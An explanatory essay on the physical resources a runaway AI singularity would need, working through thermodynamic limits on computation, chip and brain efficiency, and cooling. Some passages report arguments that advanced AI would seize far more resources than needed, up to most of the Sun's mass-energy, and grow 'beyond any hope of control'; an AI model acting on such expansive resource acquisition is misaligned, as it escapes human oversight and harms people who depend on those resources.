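# How much of Earth a runaway Singularity would need, and how thermodynamics limits its speed

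## What is being claimed, and what must a reader know to judge it?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines themselves improve machine intelligence, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Most people who write about it ask whether it will happen and whether people would survive it. A more physical question is how much of Earth it would need. Computers are made of matter and turn the energy they run on into heat, and a machine civilisation that kept improving itself would presumably build more of them. It might need the whole planet, with solar collectors on every continent and factories mining the crust for materials, or only the sunlight that falls on a few deserts.

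Part of the answer is physics that hardly anyone disputes. The rest depends on how much computation intelligence requires and what machines would do with resources they did not strictly need, and people disagree widely about both.

### What "runaway" has meant

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the remark as an early example of the idea. The remark includes no mechanism, but the statistician I. J. Good proposed one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing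 machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument is about the design of machines and leaves open how much energy they would need to run.

The word "runaway" comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The idea has changed little since, but companies now try to measure its early stages. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. It cites Anthropic's own report that, as of August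 2026, AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision.

"Runaway" also has an exact sense in models of growth. Write X for capability and suppose that it grows at the rate

X′ = g X^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly present capability feeds further progress. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Below 1 the doublings take longer and longer. Above 1 they take less and less time, and X reaches infinity on a definite date. With φ = 2, for instance, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the infinity lies two years from the start.

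Hardly anyone expects machine intelligence to become infinite, even if a model predicts it. Sandberg suggests that the model may fit for a while and then fail near the critical date, when some factor it left out takes over. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses a similar test, under which runaway is possible only if improvement grows more than proportionally with capability and resources. It then calculates ceilings from a facility's power, cooling and memory bandwidth. A runaway Singularity, then, is a period in which machine intelligence improves itself faster and faster until something outside the process limits it. This definition doesn't specify what the limit would be or how much of the Earth the machines would have used by then.

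### Which singularities need a lot of energy?

Other writers have used "singularity" to mean quite different things, and the energy required depends on the meaning. Sandberg's paper lists nine meanings. In a later essay, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, he asked how much energy each of them would require.

Only the "complexity disaster" includes steeply rising resource use in its definition. Growth runs into a shortage, an innovation overcomes it, and the next shortage arrives sooner, until a crisis forces the system to behave differently. "Accelerating change" also seems to need much more energy, although demand can fall while the acceleration continues if efficiency improves faster than activity grows. Sandberg "wildly" extrapolates present trends and finds that energy demand would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 300 years. That figure fits his 19.3-year doubling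 time for electricity, not his 44.8-year doubling time for total energy use.

A "phase transition", such as the merging of many minds into a global brain, might require a fixed amount of energy, as melting ice does, or no particular amount. An "inflexion point", where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, may or may not coincide with a peak in energy use. A "prediction horizon" means only that forecasters can no longer see ahead, which requires no energy. "Infinite progress" would need infinite resources. Sandberg rules it out, barring some very exotic cosmology, because a given mass in a given space can hold only so much information, and the speed of light limits how much mass anyone can reach by a given date.

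The remaining meanings, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence, are the closest to Good's and the ones at issue here. Sandberg calls their energy profile unclear. Superintelligence might require only a few clever insights and modest energy, or it might require an enormous computational search. He allows for a "quiet singularity" that uses very little energy, yet he suspects that living and thinking things spread into every niche open to them and use its resources as intensively as they can. These views are compatible because an intelligence may use more resources than it needs.

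### Three claims that come apart

The sufficiency claim is that a small share of Earth's sunlight and mass would be enough for intelligence far beyond humanity's. The confinement claim is that a runaway Singularity would stay within that share. The speed claim is that thermodynamic efficiency, meaning how much computing the laws of heat allow per joule, limits how fast intelligence can run or grow. None of these claims implies another. Machines that need little could still take more, and needing or taking little would not mean that heat keeps them slow.

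Suppose a few deserts could support minds far beyond ours. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on what advanced AI would do with the solar system, argues that it would turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, infrastructure and fuel within a short time, because such resources are useful for so many ends. If that is right, the machines would quickly take the Sun even though the deserts were enough, and both the confinement claim and the speed claim would fail.

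Confinement can also hold where sufficiency fails. Suppose superintelligence requires the enormous search, which would absorb most of the sunlight reaching Earth, but the machines never get that far. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) acknowledges that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does. Self-improvement would then be rapid for a while and stall at the scale of a few large power stations. The machines would stay within their small share and never get far beyond humanity because they lacked good ideas, not because heat limited them.

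The speed claim can also be true on its own. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, explains that a logic gate, the elementary switch of a computer, can erase fewer bits per operation only if it runs more slowly. A civilisation under that rule might need more computing than a small share of Earth can supply. If it ran its gates slowly to save energy, it would have to build more of them to get more done, which takes more matter and room. Thermodynamics would then limit the speed of its machines and, by doing so, cause them to spread over the planet.

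"Fast" in the speed claim also refers to both how fast a mind runs and how fast machine intelligence grows, and a limit on one need not limit the other. In what it describes as a rough research note, Forethought estimates that better software could multiply the effective computing power available to AI by about 10^12, and better software does not in itself require new power stations. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on automated manufacturing, predicts that growth in physical production will eventually be limited by how quickly machines can build physical objects. Growth could reach that limit while computers are still far from their thermodynamic limits.

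The claims also require different evidence. Physics could come close to settling sufficiency if we knew how much computing a given level of intelligence takes. Confinement depends on the machines' goals and on whether they compete with each other, so calculations about heat can't settle it.

### Energy, heat and entropy

Energy is the capacity to do work. Its unit is the joule, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. People mix the two up constantly, partly because electricity bills come in kilowatt-hours, which despite the name are amounts of energy (3.6 million joules each). For a computer the two quantities meet in a simple product:

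throughput = computing efficiency × power

Throughput is the total number of operations per second across all devices, and computing efficiency is the number of operations per joule. Forethought estimates that current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. At that efficiency, a thousand watts supports about 10^16 FLOP per second. Increasing throughput requires more power or greater efficiency.

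Heat is energy that passes from a hotter thing to a colder one and ends up in the disordered motion of particles. Temperature measures how vigorous that motion is per particle, and it determines which way heat flows. A lukewarm bath contains far more thermal energy than a cup of boiling water, but if the cup is put in the bath, heat flows from the cup to the bath. Physicists measure temperature in kelvins above absolute zero. The temperature on a warm day is about 300 kelvins, or 27 °C.

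Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of particles are compatible with what an observer can see from outside. If that number is W, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Gas in one corner of a box has far fewer possible arrangements than the same gas spread through the whole box, so its entropy is lower. The second law of thermodynamics is that total entropy does not fall, at least for anything bigger than a handful of molecules. The entropy of one thing can still fall if the entropy of another rises by at least as much, as when a refrigerator cools milk and warms the kitchen. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so a joule released at 300 kelvin carries off twice as much entropy as a joule released at 600 kelvin.

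Like the refrigerator, a computer must release heat to its surroundings. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise to compensate, and the least heat this requires is the Landauer limit. *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’* (2019), a paper about civilisations that might delay their computing until the universe is colder, summarises the argument it discusses as treating negentropy, roughly how much further entropy can rise, as the basic resource of computation and energy as a practical measure of it. A joule of sunlight can run a computer in a room, but a joule of heat in the room's air cannot, even though both are the same amount of energy.

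A one-kilowatt computer warms its room as much as a one-kilowatt heater does, because the energy it uses ends up as heat. A planet must likewise shed the waste heat from the energy used on it. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines how ever-growing energy use would affect an Earth-like world. According to Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*, they consider three outcomes, in which a civilisation overheats its planet, stops increasing its energy use, or expands into space. They had biological civilisations in mind, but machines would produce waste heat in the same way, and only the second outcome is compatible with confinement.

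Throughput also differs from the speed of any single device. Doubling the number of devices doubles the throughput, but it doesn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step has to wait for the one before. In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good expects computer pulses to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thinks that an ultraintelligent machine "will need to be ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs faster, which he called weak superhumanity, from a mind of a different quality, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. GovAI's scenario relies mostly on the number of AI systems, which could be copied and run in parallel to add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands.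 Much of that scenario would still be possible if physics limited how fast one mind can think.

### The sizes involved

The amounts of power involved range from that of a dim light bulb to that of a star, and most can be worked out with a short calculation.

| Quantity | Size | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | about 20 W | a fifth of the roughly 100 W that a resting adult uses |
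| Data centres, 2025 | about 55 GW | 485 TWh of electricity a year, over 8,760 hours |
| World energy use | about 20 TW | some 630 × 10^18 joules a year, over 3.16 × 10^7 seconds |
| Intercepted sunlight | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 1,361 W per square metre, times the area of Earth's disc |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^26 W | the same 1,361 W, over a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit |
| Earth's mass | 6 × 10^24 kg | the pull of gravity at the surface and the planet's radius |

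A gigawatt (GW) is 10^9 watts, a terawatt (TW) is 10^12 watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy from one terawatt running for an hour. The data-centre figure of 485 TWh will go out of date fastest. It is slightly above Forethought's early 2025 estimate of 1 to 1.5 per cent of world electricity, which is 300 to 450 TWh of a total of about 30,000 TWh.

Eight billion human brains together run on about 160 gigawatts, which is three times the power used by all data centres and roughly a millionth of the sunlight Earth intercepts. This figure excludes the farms, bodies and cities that sustain the brains. The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres and receives about 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Its total of a little over 2 × 10^15 watts is just over one per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts and more than a hundred times the power humanity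 now uses.

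## How much computing can one joule pay for?

Sunlight limits how much power computers on Earth can have, and the Landauer limit restricts how much computing they can get from each joule. Physicists agree on the Landauer limit, but much less on how many bits a useful calculation has to erase or how many calculations a mind requires.

### The least heat for one erased bit

A bit is a physical thing with two possible states, such as a tiny capacitor that either holds a charge or doesn't. If both states are equally likely, the number of possible arrangements, W, is 2, so the bit's entropy is k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. To erase the bit, the computer resets it to 0 whichever state it was in. That leaves only one possible arrangement, and since ln 1 is zero, the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2.

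The heat Q that the bit releases must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much, so

Q/T ≥ k ln 2, which gives Q ≥ kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The limit is lower at lower temperatures, but keeping a computer colder than its surroundings also takes energy.

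A computer can't avoid the limit by reading the bit first and flipping it only if it is a 1, because it then holds a record of what it read, and that record is another bit it must erase. If it never erases anything, the limit doesn't apply, which is the idea behind reversible computing.

*Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit in its modern form. The heat that flows into each part of the surroundings, divided by that part's temperature and summed over all the parts, must be at least as large as the fall in the computer's Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain its state is. A bit that is 1 nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the minimum heat needed to reset it is a little under half that for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

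Wolpert and colleagues nevertheless call the limit "almost useless" for analysing real computers. A computer could reach it only if its designers were free to use any physical process, and every restriction adds heat. For example, if two bits always have the same value, they hold only one bit of uncertainty between them. The minimum heat for erasing the pair is therefore kT ln 2, but circuits that erase each bit separately release twice that. Computing faster or more precisely also adds heat. So does using a clock, because it makes the chip repeat the same physical process in every cycle, and a process that wastes no energy for one mix of starting states will waste some for others. The Landauer limit therefore gives the most computing a joule could do, but not how close any machine will come to it.

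### From erased bits to arithmetic

Forethought estimates how many bits an arithmetic operation erases by comparing the bits that go in with the bits that come out. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases 8. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, that allows 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which is three million times the 10^13 that chips achieved in March 2025, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

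The chips of 2026 have hardly changed this figure. NVIDIA specifies 7 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its new Rubin processors, which is 7 × 10^12 per joule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second for a single processor drawing roughly 1.8 kilowatts, or 9 × 10^12 per joule, excluding the power used by the rest of the site. Both are peak figures, which real programs seldom reach.

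The number of operations per joule depends on how many bits each number has. The same site performs 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and up to 2 × 10^21 on 4-bit numbers. Operations on shorter numbers also erase fewer bits. If a 4-bit operation erases about 5 bits, the ceiling is 7 × 10^19 operations per joule, again about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 2 × 10^13 achieved in practice. For 32-bit operations, Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks*, compares a minimum of roughly 10^-19 joules per operation with about 10^-11 in practice, a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

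Tkachenko doesn't think a neural network has to erase this much. It mostly weights and adds signals, and he argues that light or an electric field passing through a suitable material could in principle do that without erasing anything. Erasure is unavoidable only when an artificial neuron switches on or off. A network with as many neurons as the brain, each switching about ten times a second, might erase as few as 10^12 bits per second, for which the Landauer limit is three billionths of a watt. He doubts such a network would match a real brain. Still, Forethought's figure is an upper limit only for digital arithmetic that discards its inputs.

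### Why real chips use so much more

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energies for CMOS, the standard technology of silicon chips. Dividing each energy by the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin shows how many times the limit it is.

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 J | 35 thousand to 35 million |
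| One FLOP on 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10^-13 J | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 J | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from a memory chip | 5 × 10^-12 J | 1.7 billion |

Some of the excess energy is needed for reliability. A device stores a bit by keeping an energy barrier between its two states. Random thermal motion can push the device over the barrier, with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. A barrier of kT ln 2 fails half the time. A barrier of 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or one electronvolt (eV), is 56 times as high and fails less than once in 10^16 attempts. Ordinary chips lose nearly all the stored energy as heat when they switch, so a higher barrier raises the energy per switch. Ho and colleagues allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability.

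Wires probably account for more of a modern chip's energy than transistors do. A signal has to charge the wire it travels along, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Shrinking the transistors leaves the energy per millimetre of wire about the same, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Lowering the voltage would save energy, but near the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, a twentieth of today's level, a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving.

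Based on the figures in the table, reading one 16-bit number from a memory chip uses as much energy as 500 operations on numbers of that size, so designers of AI chips try to reuse each number many times before fetching the next.

To estimate how far all this could improve, Ho and colleagues assumed between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches per 4-bit operation, wires that shrink along with the transistors, and voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023, after adjusting for the H100's longer numbers. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000 times. The central estimate is still about 170 to 240 times better than Rubin's 4-bit figures, because much of the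 gain since 2023 has come from shorter numbers, which the H100 comparison already adjusted for.

Even a perfected CMOS chip would perform about 10,000 times fewer 4-bit operations per joule than Landauer's limit allows. The estimate leaves out chips that compute with light, with analogue signals or reversibly, and chips that combine memory with logic. A machine intelligence that had exhausted the 200-fold gain available from CMOS would presumably try those next.

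### Is the brain already near the limit?

If evolution has already brought the brain close to the thermodynamic limit, artificial minds can't run on much less than its 20 watts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, argues that the brain is close to it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, is a reply to Cannell.

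Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs an energy barrier of about 1 eV. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.02 eV, so he multiplies it by about 50. DaemonicSigil objects that a device could in principle recover most of the barrier energy when it erases the bit, and would have to release only the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, however reliable it was. Cannell replies that all conventional computers, including the brain, do lose the barrier energy. Both can be right if the factor of 50 comes from how chips and neurons work rather than from the second law.

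Cannell's and DaemonicSigil's estimates differ even more for multiplication. Cannell estimates that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 eV in a synapse, the junction between two neurons, because an analogue signal needs many charged particles to be precise. DaemonicSigil replies that the minimum for digital multiplication is less than 0.32 eV and that no law of physics requires multiplication to be analogue. Cannell rejects this figure because it leaves out reliable switching and the wires between the gates.

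DaemonicSigil points out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell accepts that optical signals lose very little energy, but considers them far too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip or a brain. DaemonicSigil agrees about optics but asks why superconductors, some of which already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, couldn't be used instead.

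A simpler objection appears in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, an online discussion from 2023. Each time a signal crosses a synapse, about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry it and thousands of ions flow through the membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back. One commenter couldn't see how a process with so many irreversible steps could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell replied that besides passing on a bit, a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and adjusts that strength as the brain learns. He thinks the stored value needs about 8 bits of precision. The commenter still saw no explanation for a 10,000-fold redundancy.

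Cannell has conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation", and that reversible computers could eventually do better. DaemonicSigil allows that the brain might be the most efficient computer anyone can build, but in that case engineering would set the limit, far short of the thermodynamic one. DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument about the physics, though Cannell may still be right about the machines that people know how to build.

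How close the brain comes to the Landauer limit also depends on what counts as its computation. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with two models of a neuron. In the simple one, a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. The whole brain would then lose about 10^11 bits per second, and its 20 watts would be some 11 orders of magnitude more than the limit requires. The other model simulates the neuron's electrical currents in detail and needs 1.2 million FLOP per second. If every synapse does that much computation, Sandberg finds that the brain is within a factor of 17 of the limit. However, he uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules for the Landauer limit at body temperature. The correct value, kT ln 2 at 310 kelvin, is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, which reduces the factor to about 7.

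The sufficiency claim doesn't depend on who is right, because even at the brain's efficiency, all of humanity's thinking takes only about a millionth of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Another commenter in the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* discussion noted that an AI as capable as a person could use a thousand times the brain's power and still cost less in electricity than a minimum-wage worker. That much power is 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that all the power the world now generates, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such machines. That limit applies to today's power stations, whereas the sunlight on the Sahara, before conversion losses, would run 100 billion.

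### Does energy use rule out superintelligence?

Some writers have argued that a machine at least as clever as a person would need an impossible amount of energy. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would require more than 10 terawatts, while the brain uses about 10 watts. Closing that 10^12-fold gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at his estimate of three years per doubling.

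Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts. At 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for the computers then in use, that much power would run 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most published estimates for the brain. Graphics processors of the time needed a nanojoule or less. They could also transcribe speech passably, which is a small part of what a brain does but surely more than a hundred-billionth of it. He wrote that choosing a number of operations for the brain and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". Krauss's doubling time was also too long for AI chips, whose energy efficiency doubles about every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

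Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, offer a more elaborate argument, in the form of an equation:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(ASI) is the power that an artificial superintelligence would need, and E(brain) is the power that a human brain uses, estimated at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy computers use than brains for the same computation, G is the number of people the machine has to outdo, and s is the margin by which it has to outdo them. With f at 2.7 × 10^13, G at eight billion and s at 3, E(ASI) is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, or 2 per cent of the Sun's output. A machine that had to outdo only one person would still need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, nearly 50 times what humanity uses.

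Most of this comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss project that simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to cover one second of brain activity. With the 10^11 neurons of a human brain, it would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still run 30,000 times slower than real time. The paper gives the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10^8, but it is 2.25 × 10^8, so the final results are four times too high.

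The Landauer limit reveals a more basic problem than the factor of four. At the stated computing speed, the scaled-up simulation would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of thought. In that second a brain uses 12 joules, which at body temperature can erase at most 4 × 10^21 bits. If the brain carried out the same operations, it would do a hundred of them for every bit it had the energy to erase. Unless the brain computes reversibly, that is impossible, and it would be impossible even if the supercomputer had run at a tenth of its stated speed. Most of those operations must therefore go into calculating the chemistry and voltages of cells, so their number is a poor measure of how much computing the cells do.

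Stiefel and Coggan foresee part of this objection. They agree that an AI wouldn't have to copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it would have to do the same amount of computation, and that clever programs can't substitute for it. Sandberg's answer to Krauss applies here too. The detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, while a simplified one that may reproduce the behaviour that matters takes 13. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. Stiefel and Coggan write that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". Today's AI systems consist of such neurons. The share of its own research that Anthropic reports handing to them is hard to reconcile with that certainty, although the measurement is the company's own and covers one kind of work.

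The other premises are weaker still. G is based on the assumption that a superintelligence must outdo everyone alive at once, but a runaway Singularity could begin once machines outdid the few thousand people who do AI research. The margin of three comes from the relative sizes of human and chimpanzee brains and makes little difference. The equation also holds hardware fixed at its present efficiency, although self-improving machines would work on improving it. Stiefel and Coggan do limit their conclusion to current computer architectures, and they think superintelligence is possible in principle, perhaps with organic molecules in place of silicon.

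Their equation is still useful with better numbers. Sandberg cites a median estimate of 10^18 FLOP per second for the brain, and an older estimate of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. The table leaves G and s unchanged and assumes that chips perform 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, the peak efficiency of NVIDIA's 2026 site.

| What stands in for one brain | Power for one brain | Power for eight billion brains, times three |
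|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan's simulation | 3.2 × 10^14 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| The same, with the slip corrected | 8.1 × 10^13 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| 10^18 FLOP per second on 2026 chips | 140 kW | 3.4 × 10^15 W |
| 10^15 FLOP per second on 2026 chips | 140 W | 3.4 × 10^12 W |

The result falls by 12 orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom only because the rows assume different chips and different estimates of what a brain computes. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, three times humanity's combined brainpower would take about a sixth of the energy humanity already uses. At 10^18, it would take 2 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, which is more than the Sahara receives. If CMOS chips achieve the 200-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues think is still possible, the power needed at 10^18 falls to 17 terawatts, slightly less than the world uses now.

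## Why is computing most efficient near the temperature of its surroundings?

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 77 kelvin, the temperature of boiling nitrogen, could in principle erase a bit with about a quarter of the energy it would need in a warm room. But the refrigerator that keeps it cold uses at least as much energy as the computer saves. A computer hotter than its surroundings needs more energy per bit, and only a perfect heat engine could recover all of the excess. Erasing a bit therefore takes the least total energy at ambient temperature. Temperature also affects speed, because heat leaves a computer by itself only if the computer is warmer than whatever cools it.

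### A computer colder than its surroundings

Suppose a computer at temperature T stands in surroundings at a higher ambient temperature, Ta. A refrigerator has to do work W to move the computer's heat Q into the surroundings, and that work ends up there as heat too. The computer loses entropy Q/T and the surroundings gain (Q + W)/Ta. Total entropy can't fall, so

(Q + W)/Ta ≥ Q/T, which gives Q + W ≥ Q × Ta/T

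Even an ideal refrigerator therefore multiplies the heat by Ta/T. If Q is the Landauer limit at the computer's temperature, kT ln 2, the T cancels and the total is kTa ln 2, the same as the limit for a computer at ambient temperature. Tkachenko gives the same derivation and concludes that "cooling cannot beat the thermodynamic energy bound".

Real refrigerators use much more energy than the cooling saves. *Efficient Computing*, a memo from Ambature, which holds patents on superconducting materials, compares six commercial machines that cool to 77 K in a room at 293 K. An ideal refrigerator would use 2.81 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. The best of the six, an industrial machine, uses 10.7 joules, and the worst, a miniature one, uses 25. The table applies these figures to one erased bit, in units of 10^-21 joules.

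| Computer | Heat from the bit | Refrigerator's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 293 K, no refrigerator | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| At 77 K, ideal refrigerator | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| At 77 K, best real refrigerator | 0.7 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| At 77 K, worst real refrigerator | 0.7 | 18.4 | 19.2 |

Erasing a bit at 77 K thus takes three to seven times as much energy as erasing it at room temperature.

### A computer hotter than its surroundings

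At 600 K the Landauer limit is 5.7 × 10^-21 joules per bit, twice what it is at 300 K. But if the surroundings are at 300 K, a heat engine can turn some of the computer's waste heat back into work. The most it can recover is a fraction 1 − Ta/T of the heat, where T is the computer's temperature and Ta is that of the surroundings. Here that fraction is half, so if the computer reuses the work, its net consumption falls to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The net consumption is the same at any computer temperature, since kT ln 2 × Ta/T = kTa ln 2.

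So with perfect engines and refrigerators, computing is equally efficient at every operating temperature. The only temperature that matters is the one at which the heat finally reaches the surroundings.

An engine reaches the ideal efficiency only when heat flows across vanishingly small temperature differences, which takes infinitely long, as the astronomer Jason Wright explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023). For an engine that delivers as much power as it can, he gives the efficiency limit as 1 − √(Ta/T). At 600 K that is 29 per cent instead of the ideal 50, and the net energy per bit is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, 41 per cent more than at ambient temperature. With real machinery, computing above or below ambient temperature takes more energy than computing at it.

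Heat also makes bits less reliable. The one-electronvolt energy barrier that almost never fails at 300 K would fail about four times in a billion attempts at 600 K. Getting the same reliability at 600 K requires a barrier twice as high, so a computer that loses its barrier energy at every switch would use twice as much energy.

This argument matters little for the chips of 2026, which use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that the rise in the limit between 300 K and 350 K would be undetectable in their energy use. It starts to matter once most other ways of saving energy have been used up. Even then, location on Earth makes only a modest difference. At the South Pole, where the temperature averages about 224 K, the limit is a quarter lower than in a warm room. It would be much lower still in naturally colder places in space.

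### Where speed enters

A computer at exactly the temperature of its surroundings loses no net heat to them, so it can't sustain irreversible computing at that temperature. It could run for a moment, but the heat it produced would stay inside and warm it up.

For a computer that sheds heat by conduction, into flowing water for instance, the power it can get rid of is

P = hA(T − Ta)

where A is the area of the cooled surface and h is the number of watts that each square metre sheds per kelvin of temperature difference. If the computer works at the Landauer limit, the number of bits it can erase per second is

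rate = P/(kT ln 2) = (hA/(k ln 2)) × (1 − Ta/T)

Pumped water can reach an h of about 10,000. The table uses that value for one square metre of surface in surroundings at 300 K, and assumes no engine recovers the waste heat.

| Computer's temperature | Heat flow | Energy per bit, compared with 300 K | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 K | 30 kW | 1% more | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 330 K | 300 kW | 10% more | 9.5 × 10^25 |
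| 400 K | 1,000 kW | 33% more | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 600 K | 3,000 kW | 100% more | 5.2 × 10^26 |

Near the temperature of its surroundings, a computer can run much faster for little extra energy per bit. Going from 303 K to 330 K makes it nine times as fast and takes 9 per cent more energy per bit. Going from 330 K to 600 K multiplies the rate by only 5.5 and takes 82 per cent more energy per bit. The rate can never exceed hA/(k ln 2), about 10^27 bits per second for this surface, because a hotter computer sheds more heat but also releases more with every bit. A real computer would reach other limits first, because water boils at 373 K at normal pressure and most silicon chips are not built to run much hotter than that.

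Designers can avoid most of the extra 10 per cent in energy by adding surface area. About nine square metres at 303 K support as much computing as one at 330 K. Designers can trade energy, area and speed against each other, and there is no temperature at which computing has to stop getting faster.

At Forethought's figure of 10 erased bits per FLOP, even the square metre at 330 K, one of the table's modest rows, would support almost 10^25 FLOP per second, nearly ten million times the median estimate of 10^18 for a human brain. A machine anywhere near the Landauer limit could therefore compute very fast before its temperature made it much less efficient.

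### A radiator facing cold space

In space there is no water or air to carry heat away, so a computer has to radiate it. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates

P = σAT^4

where σ (sigma) is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. This ignores the faint radiation that arrives from space itself. Dividing by kT ln 2 gives a rate of σAT^3/(k ln 2). Since T is (P/σA)^(1/4), the rate in terms of power is

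rate = (σA)^(1/4) × P^(3/4)/(k ln 2)

For a given radiator, the rate of erasures grows as P^(3/4), where P is the power, so doubling the power makes the computer only 68 per cent faster. At 300 K, a square metre radiates 460 watts and supports 1.6 × 10^23 erasures per second. At 600 K, it radiates 16 times as much power but supports only eight times as many erasures per second.

A larger radiator also helps, but with the power held fixed, doubling the rate of computing takes 16 times the material (Wright 2020). This is why a computer in space wouldn't settle near the temperature of its surroundings, which is about 3 K. Cooling from 300 K to 30 K would reduce the energy per bit tenfold, but each square metre of radiator would emit only a ten-thousandth as much heat.

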